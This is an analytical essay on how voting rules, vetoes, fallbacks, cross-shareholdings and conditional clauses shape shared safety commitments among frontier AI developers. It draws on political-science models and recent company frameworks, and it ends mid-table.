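Lowering the approval threshold slightly removes most of the difficulty of passing a change. On the same assumptions, at least five of six developers accept about 97% of the time, and at least seventeen of twenty accept about 98% of the time. The founder rule passes a change only 86% of the time. It did as well as the five-of-six rule when each member was equally likely to accept or refuse, but when members usually agree, the most common obstacle is a single refusal. A change can pass the five-of-six rule despite any single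 refusal, but it fails under the founder rule if the member who refuses is a founder.

Members may not decide independently, and the share of changes that pass depends heavily on how much their refusals overlap. Suppose each developer refuses 5% of proposals. If they all refuse the same 5%, perhaps because those tests would cost any company too much, 95% of changes pass whether there are six members or twenty. If no two developers ever refuse the same proposal, six of them would block 30% of changes and twenty would block every one. Rivals may be closer to the second case on a test that delays one company and helps the rest. Nobody has measured how often frontier developers would refuse each other's proposals, so the 5% refusal rate is only an illustration.

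Aarne and Petrie observe that when every party must approve a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant party largely determines how much risk the whole system accepts, and a larger group will generally include a more risk-tolerant party. By the same logic, the most cautious member determines whether the rules can be loosened. If a group's two newest members are its most risk-tolerant and its most cautious, the rules may become almost impossible to tighten or loosen.

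### Do the indices measure anything real?

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that power indices are the wrong tool for studying real institutions. They object that the indices either ignore what members want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argue that no index can capture the strategy a procedure allows, especially when control of the agenda moves from one institution to another.

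In the example of the six developers, Fir's influence depends on the others' preferences even when the voting rule stays the same. Under the founder rule, Fir is decisive with probability 1/32 if everyone votes by coin toss. If the three founders instead always agree with each other, the probability rises to 1/8, because they are all in favour half the time rather than one time in eight. If Damson also supports whatever the founders want, they never need Fir's vote, and the probability falls to zero.

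Control of the agenda can matter as much as voting power. Suppose the current text requires no extended testing, and six developers prefer different test lengths: 14 days for Alder, 12 for Birch, 10 for Cedar, 6 for Damson, 4 for Elm and none for Fir. A change needs four votes, and each developer votes for any proposal that is closer to its preferred length than the current text is. If only Alder can make a proposal, it can get 11 days, because Damson narrowly prefers 11 days to none and supplies the fourth vote. If only Elm can make a proposal, it proposes 4 days and everyone except Fir accepts. Each developer has one vote and a Banzhaf index of 1/6 in both cases, but the test is nearly three times as long when Alder writes the proposal.

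Defenders of the indices reply that they leave out preferences on purpose. Felsenthal and Machover treat a voting rule as an empty shell and use an index to measure how much power the rule itself gives each seat. They think this is the right thing to measure when designing a constitution, because governments, alliances and policies keep changing. Britain and Spain, for example, may disagree strongly about fishing but largely agree on another issue. They accept that someone studying actual power must take preferences into account, but they would use the power that comes from the rule as a benchmark.

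They also try to show that the two approaches can be joined. Three other scholars, Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, had proposed measuring power by how close outcomes tend to land to what a member wants. The calculation gives each member a preferred outcome, chosen at random according to whatever the analyst knows, lets the members vote on a proposal, and records the distance between the result and each member's preference. It then compares a member's average distance with that of a "dummy", a voter whose vote never matters:

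power = (dummy's average distance − member's average distance) ÷ dummy's average distance

Felsenthal and Machover prove that this measure equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant if the outcomes form a perfectly symmetrical space and all preferences and proposals are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The constant is 1 when there are only two possible outcomes. An analyst who starts from preferences and then assumes no knowledge of them therefore arrives at the Banzhaf measure.

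In their rejoinder *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that if an analyst assumes no knowledge and treats all future states of the world as equally likely, the results depend on how the analyst divides those states. If the possible futures are a stricter text, the present text and a looser one, a stricter text has a probability of one in three. If the analyst counts a stricter cyber test and a stricter biological test as separate futures, the probability becomes one in two. Felsenthal and Machover accept that choosing the possible outcomes and their probabilities is not easy, and that the answer depends on the choice.

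The defenders have a good but incomplete case when six developers are writing a charter. The developers cannot know what amendments someone will propose in five years, and a rule that makes founders seven times as influential is worth noticing whatever those amendments are. But the developers already know some of their own interests. Fir, for example, knows that it is behind and that long tests will hurt it more than they hurt Alder. Fir can use an index to compare two draft charters, but not to predict whether the two-week test will pass.

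### Founders, fees and expertise

Founders are the most obvious candidates for extra influence because they write the first charter. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could give themselves something like the founder rule in their planned authority, though there are no reports that they intend to.

Aarne and Petrie expect powerful parties to insist on this kind of protection. They imagine an agreement in which AI chips enforce a set of rules and major states approve each update. If a supermajority could approve updates, the other states might collude against any major state that couldn't block an update alone, for instance by slowing down the type of chip it mostly uses. So major states would bargain for an effective veto, whatever the formal rule. Smaller states could share a single approval, much as Damson, Elm and Fir do under the founder rule. Aarne and Petrie also think that some large multinational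 companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

Their agreement is hypothetical and mostly concerns states, but a leading developer would have a similar reason to want a veto, since its rivals could write a test that only its models fail. They also argue that a party might accept less than a veto if it is unsure whether it will be the one outvoted, because it may value the group's ability to restrain a member that becomes too powerful.

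Membership tests can give votes to developers with a technical lead. Under a definition like the Frontier Model Forum's, membership depends heavily on which benchmarks count. If the six developers adopted a similar test and then chose coding benchmarks on which Fir does badly, Fir could lose its seat without breaking any rule. The other five might regret this, because a five-sixths rule would then require all five votes to pass a change, giving each member a veto.

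Votes could also be proportional to the fees members pay, though the Forum does not say that its own votes are. Suppose the six developers adopted this rule and a change needed 67% of the votes. Alder pays 40% of the costs, Birch 25%, Cedar 15%, Damson 10%, Elm 6% and Fir 4%. Alder would have a veto, since the others have only 60% of the votes. The Banzhaf shares would be 43% for Alder, 29% for Birch, just under 10% each for Cedar and Damson, and just under 5% each for Elm and Fir. Cedar would therefore have the same influence as Damson despite paying 50% more.

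Expertise can make influence unequal even when everyone has one vote. Suppose only Alder has trained a model capable enough to make the two-week test worthwhile. Elm and Fir have to ask Alder how long the test really takes and what it finds. If they usually believe the answer, Alder in effect has three votes on technical questions, although it cannot instruct either of them. Independent evaluators would weaken this advantage if they could examine the same model and report to all six.

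The power to make proposals might belong to a chair, a technical committee or the staff. Developers with people to spare for drafting will probably have more of this power. A small company that wants more influence might therefore do better to ask for the right to put proposals to a vote than for a second vote.

### Do shareholdings tie votes together?

Some of the companies that would vote on shared commitments own shares in others. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4%, according to the final prospectus for Anthropic's 19 November stock market listing, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6% if it exchanged them all.

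Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion to a private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing, and that Microsoft also took part. At the listing price, Nvidia's purchase comes to about 0.9% of the company, on top of any shares it already held.

Microsoft's main stake, in OpenAI, fell from about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Amazon paid $50 billion for roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments itself, has therefore invested in two of the other signers.

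Suppose that Elm buys a large part of Fir, and the two always vote together from then on. Under a five-of-six rule, two refusals were already enough to block a change, but now whenever one refuses, so does the other, so the pair has a veto. Yet its Banzhaf index is 5/17, or 29%, which is less than the 33% that Elm and Fir had between them as separate voters. The pair is no less likely to be decisive than before, but its share falls because the other four have become more likely to be decisive.

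Garrett and Tsebelis argued against power indices by asking why Mediterranean governments would ever vote as a bloc in the EU's Council if, as the indices implied, doing so reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the figures showed only a fall in the bloc's relative share of power, from about 0.32 to 0.25. The bloc's absolute chance of being decisive would be 0.355, while its four members' separate chances add up to 0.325. They warn against reading much into that sum, because two members can be decisive in the same vote. In any case, a company considering an alliance should look first at what the alliance can block.

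An ownership tie between members would matter especially in the planned standards authority, because it has only three founders, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If two votes out of three could pass a standard, and Google and Anthropic always voted together, OpenAI's vote would never change the outcome. If a standard needed all three votes, OpenAI could still block it.

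However, the shares do not let Google tell Anthropic how to vote. Lichtenberg reports that all of Amazon's and Google's holdings are Class N stock, which has no vote, and that Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a special share held by a company they organised. That company would have 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks the large technology companies have avoided controlling stakes only because those would raise concerns, and sees the investments as hedges in case their own AI work fails.

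A stake without votes can still bring its owner's interests closer to the company's, without making them the same. If a new test took $10 billion off Anthropic's value, Google would lose about $1.3 billion, which gives it some reason to vote against the test. But if the same test also moved $2 billion worth of business from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, Google would gain more than it lost.

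Anthropic's dependence on its investors may matter more. According to Lichtenberg, it has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes the company's warning that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power. Anthropic could therefore hesitate to vote for a standard that a supplier disliked, even if the supplier made no threat.

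Microsoft depends on OpenAI in a different way, because it sells to OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of the total. A shared limit on how fast OpenAI could train new models might therefore reduce Microsoft's sales of computing power as well as the value of its shares.

There is no record of these companies voting on a shared commitment, so the nearest evidence of whether they would vote together is which declarations they sign. Anthropic backed the Paris call in November and Google did not, although Google already owned a large part of Anthropic. This suggests that an investor and the company it has invested in can take different sides in public, but it is only one disagreement, and signing a declaration is different from voting on a test that would delay a product.

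## What does a veto protect, and what does it cost?

Under unanimity, Fir can block any change. Whether it wants to depends on the change and on what applies if it refuses. George Tsebelis, one of the two critics of power indices, built a theory around such preferences to compare governments. His 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players*, he argues that large departures from existing policy become harder as veto players become more numerous or their views move further apart. He calls this "policy stability", a term that does not imply the policy is good.

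Under unanimity, each of the six developers is a veto player. Anyone who knows their preferences can work out which texts they can change.

### Which texts can a vote change?

Suppose the strictness of a safety text runs from 0 to 100. Fir prefers a text at 20, Elm at 35, Damson at 50, Cedar at 60, Birch at 70 and Alder at 85. The current text is at 40. As in the example of test lengths, each developer votes for whichever text is closer to its preferred level.

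Under unanimity the text stays at 40, because Fir opposes any increase and Alder opposes any decrease. The same two developers would block any change to a text at any level from 20 to 85. All six would agree on which way to move a text only if it were outside that range, and so too lax or too strict for all of them. For example, they would all raise a text at 10.

If a change needs five votes, two developers can block it. Elm and Fir both oppose raising any text at 35 or above, and Alder and Birch both oppose lowering any text at 70 or below. If a change needs four votes, Damson must join Elm and Fir to block an increase, and Cedar must join Alder and Birch to block a decrease.

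| Votes needed | Levels that no vote can change | What a vote can do to a text at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 20 to 85 | Nothing |
| Five | 35 to 70 | Nothing |
| Four | 50 to 60 | Raise it to just under 60 |

So only the four-vote rule tightens the present text. Damson supplies the fourth vote. Its preferred level is 50, so it would accept 59, which is nine points away, over 40, which is ten.

The positions of the veto players matter more here than their number. If a seventh developer that prefers 55 joined under unanimity, the frozen range would still be 20 to 85, because Fir or Alder would already block any change the newcomer would block. If the newcomer preferred 5, the range would grow to 5 to 85.

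The levels in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find out because a developer that wants 20 has good reason to say it wants 35. Ganghof (2003) reviews research on veto players and distinguishes studies that assume what the players want from studies that try to measure it. Strictness can also rarely be measured on a single scale. Fir might accept a longer test in return for a later starting date, and a model with only one scale leaves out such trades.

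### A veto can stop loosening too

A rule that makes tightening easier also makes loosening easier. Suppose the six adopt the four-vote rule and tighten the text to 55. A year later, competition is fiercer and every developer's preferred level has dropped by 20 points. Fir now wants 0, Elm 15, Damson 30, Cedar 40, Birch 50 and Alder 65. All except Alder want a level below 55, so further votes can lower the text until it settles between 30 and 40. Under unanimity, it would have stayed at 40 throughout.

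In this case, the four-vote rule produces a stricter text for a year, then one that is probably laxer than the original. If preferences had risen by 20 points instead, unanimity would have kept the text at 40 even though five of the six developers wanted a stricter one. Someone who cares only about strictness therefore can't decide whether to support a veto without a view on which way the developers' preferences will move.

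### What if the text lapses?

So far, a failed vote has left the text at 40. Now suppose the text expires in December and, without a new agreement, drops to 10, perhaps a bare promise to do some testing. Approval still requires unanimity.

Fir prefers 20, so it will accept a new text up to 30, which is as far from 20 as 10 is. The other five would all take 30 over 10, including Alder, which wants 85. The members can therefore agree on at most 30, which is laxer than the text that expired. A sunset clause meant to force a debate about stricter tests would have loosened the commitment.

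If the text instead lapses to 95, perhaps an outside laboratory's most demanding set of tests, Alder's veto matters most. Alder prefers 85 and will accept nothing below 75. The other five would like to go much lower, but they prefer 75 to 95, so the new text will be at 75 or above.

Both cases require unanimity, yet the outcome is at most 30 in one and at least 75 in the other. Replacing unanimity with the four-vote rule, while keeping 40 as the fallback, raises the outcome by less than 20 points. The fallback can therefore matter more than the approval threshold, and some proposals for AI agreements rely on a strict threshold.

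This result assumes that nobody leaves. A text at 75 is 55 points above what Fir wants, so Fir may prefer no commitment at all. Fir would also foresee the problem. If the developers needed its consent to adopt a fallback of 95, it would refuse, because the present text at 40 suits it far better than anything that could follow.

### Who writes the proposal?

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when one party controls the proposals and everyone else can only accept or reject them. In their main example, officials in an American school district propose a budget, residents vote on it, and the law determines how much the schools get if it fails. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the officials want the largest budget they can get.

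The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the officials can ask for. A resident who wants a school budget of $10 million, and prefers whichever option is closer to it, will accept $19 million if the schools get nothing after a no vote. If the schools would instead keep last year's $9 million, the same resident will reject anything above $11 million.

A change in Oregon's school budget rules provided a real-world test. Before 1987, the fallback when voters rejected a school district's budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that the higher fallback sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

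Suppose only Alder may propose a new safety text, and a change needs four votes. With the present text as the fallback, Alder can get just under 60. If the text would instead lapse to 10, Alder can get its preferred level of 85. Damson again supplies the fourth vote, because 85 is 35 points from its preferred level and 10 is 40 points away. If Fir is the sole proposer and the text would lapse to 10, Fir can propose 20 and everyone will accept. An expiry date therefore gives a lot of power to whoever drafts the replacement. Romer and Rosenthal gave a similar warning about plans to make US government programmes justify their whole budgets every five years. They thought the threat of a zero budget might help agencies whose work most legislators wanted to continue.

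The drafter loses most of this power if others can make counter-proposals before the text lapses. Under the four-vote rule, four developers can always find a text they prefer to one at 85, and the final text will fall between 50 and 60. Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes a single vote and officials who know exactly what the voters want, which doesn't describe developers that meet regularly.

### The price of consent

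In the examples so far, a developer only votes yes or no, but it could also sell its consent. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of how people would choose voting rules. They write in the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions" that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly of an essential resource, "his consent", and can try to get the entire benefit of an agreement for himself.

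Suppose the two-week test is worth $10 million each to Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson, because customers will trust their models more, and costs Elm and Fir $4 million each in delays. The net gain is $32 million, enough to compensate Elm and Fir and leave everyone better off.

Under unanimity, the four supporters need both Elm and Fir to agree. If Elm settles for $4 million, Fir can ask for $30 million and the supporters will still come out $6 million ahead. The price Fir can charge has little to do with what the test costs it. But Elm can make the same calculation, and if each asks for $30 million, there is no deal. Damson could also pretend to have doubts to get a payment. As Buchanan and Tullock note in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, each party to such a bargain has reason to hide its true preferences.

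If the test needs only five votes, the supporters can buy whichever vote is cheaper. Fir might accept less than $4 million, because if Elm sells its vote first, Fir will suffer the delay and receive nothing. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. They think getting consent from 80% of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because no single owner is indispensable.

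Removing one veto saves the supporters a lot of money and argument, but it also removes Fir's protection, so Fir may have to pay $4 million for a test it voted against.

In return for its consent, Fir might ask for the use of Alder's testing staff, a six-month exemption or support for another amendment instead of money. Published accounts of existing AI agreements do not describe any such trade, so the argument rests on theory and on experience elsewhere, such as India's conduct at the WTO.

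### How many votes should a change need?

Buchanan and Tullock turn this conflict into a method for choosing a voting rule. A person who must choose a rule before knowing which decisions will come up faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm from decisions that others make against the person's interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement and the value of bargains that never get made. They rise as more people have to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock expect the rise to be steep near unanimity, when holding out becomes worthwhile. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

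The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Because it does, the choice depends on the subject. The chapter predicts that people will insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property and accept fewer votes for more routine matters. A developer might similarly want a veto over a proposal to hand its model's weights to an outside laboratory, but not over a proposal to replace 20 outdated test prompts.

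One objection to unanimity is that it blocks changes that would help many members a lot and hurt a few slightly. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, attribute this objection to Guttman and reply that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, as in the case of the two-week test. That is correct, but compensation depends on successful bargaining, and the steep rise in decision-making costs is a reason to doubt that the bargaining will succeed.

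A larger problem for safety commitments is that the method counts only the burdens on the person choosing the rule. If six developers fail to adopt a test and a model then helps someone carry out an attack, most of the harm falls on people who had no vote. The rule that is best for all six developers could therefore still be bad for the public.

Douglas Rae, a political scientist, asked how often a typical member would get its way under different voting rules. Taylor (1969), in *Critique and comment*, proved Rae's result that simple majority makes a member least likely to support a motion that fails or oppose one that passes, provided that members vote independently and do not know their future preferences.

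With six developers, a simple majority is four votes. The table shows a developer's chances if each of the six votes by tossing a fair coin.

| Votes needed | A change it wants fails | A change it opposes passes | It gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Five | 41% | 2% | 58% |
| Six | 48% | 0% | 52% |

Unanimity protects a developer from every change it opposes, but it also blocks nearly every change it wants. A developer may not consider an unwanted change and the failure of a wanted one equally bad, although Rae and Taylor treat them that way by adding them together. On the figures in the table, four votes is the best rule if an unwanted change hurts the developer less than twice as much as the failure of a wanted one. Five votes is best between twice and five times, and unanimity is best above five times. Fir could accept the Rae–Taylor theorem and still want a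 veto, because a single bad amendment might put it out of business.

The assumption that members vote independently is also doubtful for companies in the same market. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) show in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that majority rule is best for the members in many settings, but that another rule is better for all of them in some settings where their preferences are correlated.

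Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, look for a rule under which at least one member gets its way more than half the time, whatever the pattern of preferences. Unanimity can fall far short of this. Suppose that the six developers consider six tests, and each test would delay a different developer, which vetoes it. Every developer gets its way once and loses five times, although each would probably have accepted its own delay in exchange for the other five tests. If only four votes were needed, all six tests would pass. The four-vote rule does worst when every vote splits three–three, in which case developers get their way half the time on average.

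Nakada and colleagues also describe how a group can agree on a voting rule for incompatible reasons. If supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of the members are on their side, both will vote for a two-thirds rule, and at least one side will be wrong. The founders of an AI standards body could make the same mistake if some expect most future amendments to tighten its standards and others expect most to loosen them.

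### Delay in the laboratory

Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on the claim that people bargain harder when they have a veto. This is not obvious, because a person with a veto might be more willing to say yes, to avoid being the one who ruined the deal.

Miller and Vanberg tested the claim with 48 students at the University of Oxford, who played in groups of three that each had £20 to divide. Every member proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random to count. For half of the students, a proposal needed two votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three. If the chosen proposal passed, the game ended. If not, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 times in changing groups, and each received their earnings from one randomly chosen game.

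In the first round, 87% of proposals had enough votes to pass under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap would appear even if the students behaved identically under both rules, since three votes are harder to get than two. So Miller and Vanberg also compared how individuals responded to similar offers. In theory, students should be roughly indifferent between accepting and rejecting 30% of the money, because they could expect that much from the next round. They accepted about 90% of offers above 31% under either rule. When the offer was 30%, they rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule.

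Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that refusing is riskier under majority rule, because the other two can make a deal without the person who refused. Many pairs did, and in the last ten games under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%. The students with a veto got fairer offers but waited longer for agreement, the trade-off Buchanan and Tullock described.

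The experiment is small, and Miller and Vanberg warn that their test of the difference in passage rates may overstate its statistical significance. The students also could not talk to each other. In a later experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, participants could talk, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone made a proposal. Groups talked for longer under unanimity. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused extra delay in both small and large groups. They had expected a stronger effect in large groups but did not find one.

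In these games, delay shrinks the money for the whole group, but Fir loses nothing while the old text stays in force. Real negotiations over a safety text could therefore last much longer than the experiments suggest, unless the fallback is also bad for the company holding out.

A quick agreement can also be a mistake. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* discusses cases in which the amount to be divided is likely to grow, so the group would do better to wait. Earlier theoretical work by Eraslan and Merlo shows that majority rule can lead a group to settle too soon in such cases, because members who have the votes now may not have them later. Likewise, four developers who have a majority in March might adopt a mediocre test then, even though a much better one will be ready in September.

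## Can a developer block a change without voting?

A developer that loses a vote can still refuse to carry out the decision by leaving, by staying and quietly doing less than it promised, or by announcing that its restraint depends on its rivals' restraint. A company that never joined, and so has no vote, can also limit what the members are willing to agree to.

### Leaving and refusing to join

On the strictness scale used earlier, the six developers' text is at 40. Four votes can change it, and Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson want to raise it to 59. Fir prefers 20, which is 39 points from 59 but only 20 from zero, the level of commitment it would have if it left. Its threat to leave is therefore believable.

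Suppose the four supporters care about the total strictness across all six companies. Six companies at 40 make 240, and five at 59 make 295, so the supporters should pass the change even if Fir leaves. But Elm may then leave too. Elm prefers 35, so at first it would rather accept 59 than leave. Once it has to compete with an unrestrained Fir, its preferred level might fall to 25, and leaving would become the better option. Four companies at 59 make only 236, so the supporters would have done better to keep the old text. Elm and Fir are one vote short of blocking the change at the meeting, but Fir's threat to leave could be enough to stop it.

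Fir's threat to leave is weaker if leaving would lose it large customers that buy only from members, or if a law applies to Fir whether or not it signs, as with the EU code.

Companies that never joined can have a similar effect. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that the US lead over China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than that lead, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. On this view, if the lead were six months, the members could not safely agree to a nine-month delay, even unanimously. Chinese developers would in effect set the maximum delay without a vote. The length of the lead is disputed, so a member that dislikes a long delay can argue that the lead is short.

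### Staying and doing less

Fir could vote for the two-week test, assign two inexperienced testers to it, and report that it complied. This would hurt Fir less than leaving and attract less attention.

Some evidence suggests that developers loosen their own policies without clearly saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the safety frameworks that developers published after the Seoul summit, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not identify 64% of material changes on a strict count and 30% on a lenient one. On the strict count, companies left unannounced 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. xAI, which signed at Seoul, published no account of any of its four revisions.

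These figures probably need some discounting. Zhu counts a change that moves in both directions as a weakening, a language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently. The frameworks are each company's own policy, but the Seoul commitments leave most of the detail to them, so a signer that weakens its framework also does less under the shared text.

A company can also fall short of a commitment without planning to. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter thezvi in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators in but had not given them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He called the original promise excellent. If he is right, the companies have narrowed that promise in practice without rivals having a vote.

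### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Third, a developer can resist a common standard by promising restraint only if its rivals show it too. Anthropic moved in this direction when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

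Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the new structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to advance the recommendations by example and advocacy, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment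 and its safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. Carrying out this plan would not necessarily give a company the security Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Thinking that a rival was likely to refuse was therefore enough for Anthropic to drop its promise, even without an actual refusal.

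GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed a capability level for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult. The timing fits GovAI's account, but it also fits a less flattering one, that Anthropic rewrote the policy because it might soon have had to keep an expensive promise.

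Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied in the comments that the old text read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

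I think most readers of the two texts would agree that the critic has the stronger argument, because being able to amend a promise is different from having a condition written into it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to rewrite the text publicly before going ahead without adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it can go ahead without them and still comply.

To go ahead while relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, Anthropic must get its risk report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance. Normally, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'. Those two executives propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after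 consulting the trust. In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

### What the clauses on rivals require

Anthropic's policy now has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the level for automating AI research described above.

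If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it does. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

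That does not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

By contrast, when OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

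The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society if only one company adopts them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, which requires a rival to release something dangerous first.

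The clauses differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which will often be the case. OpenAI's requirements stay in place until it has confirmed that a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's duty to match its competitors begins only once it has strong evidence that they are all careful. So if Fir keeps its safeguards secret, a company with OpenAI's clause has to keep meeting its requirements, while a company with Anthropic's has no duty to match anyone. Each company judges the evidence for itself.

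### How one refusal can release everyone

Suppose all six developers adopt Anthropic's second commitment and each has a highly capable model. Five have excellent safeguards and Fir does not. The duty to match one another applies only if all competitors can show their models are safe, so Fir's failure releases the other five from it and blocks the common standard as a veto would block an amendment.

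A refusal can also spread through clauses that tolerate some laxity. Suppose Elm will relax its safeguards if one rival does, Damson if two do, Cedar if three do, Birch if four do, and Alder only if all five others do. If Fir relaxes, Elm follows, then Damson, Cedar, Birch and finally Alder, which would have tolerated four lax rivals. If Elm had tolerated one, only Fir would have relaxed. The outcome can therefore depend on a small difference in one company's clause.

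How likely this is in practice depends on what counts as comparable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' policies. Seven set conditions for halting development and eight for halting deployment, while Cohere, Nvidia and xAI set neither. If a company's commitments depended on every rival having such conditions, it would have been free to relax those commitments from the start, though it could reasonably have ignored a rival whose models were far from the frontier.

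Such clauses give Fir a reason not to refuse if it knows that its refusal will release everybody and it would suffer from the result. Whether that reason is strong enough is a question for game theory.

### A participation game

Suppose each of the six developers decides whether to restrain itself. A developer that does so loses 3 and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each developer gets 6 − 3 = 3 if all six restrain themselves and 0 if none do.

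Without a further rule, no developer restrains itself. A developer that does so loses 3 and gets back only 1, whatever the others do, so it is always better off by 2 if it does nothing.

Now suppose the agreement takes effect only if at least four developers sign. If exactly four do, each signer gets 4 − 3 = 1. A signer that withdrew would cancel the agreement and get 0, so it stays. Each of the two developers that didn't sign gets 4 and would get only 5 − 3 = 2 by joining, so it stays out.

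| Minimum number of signers | Who restrains itself | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
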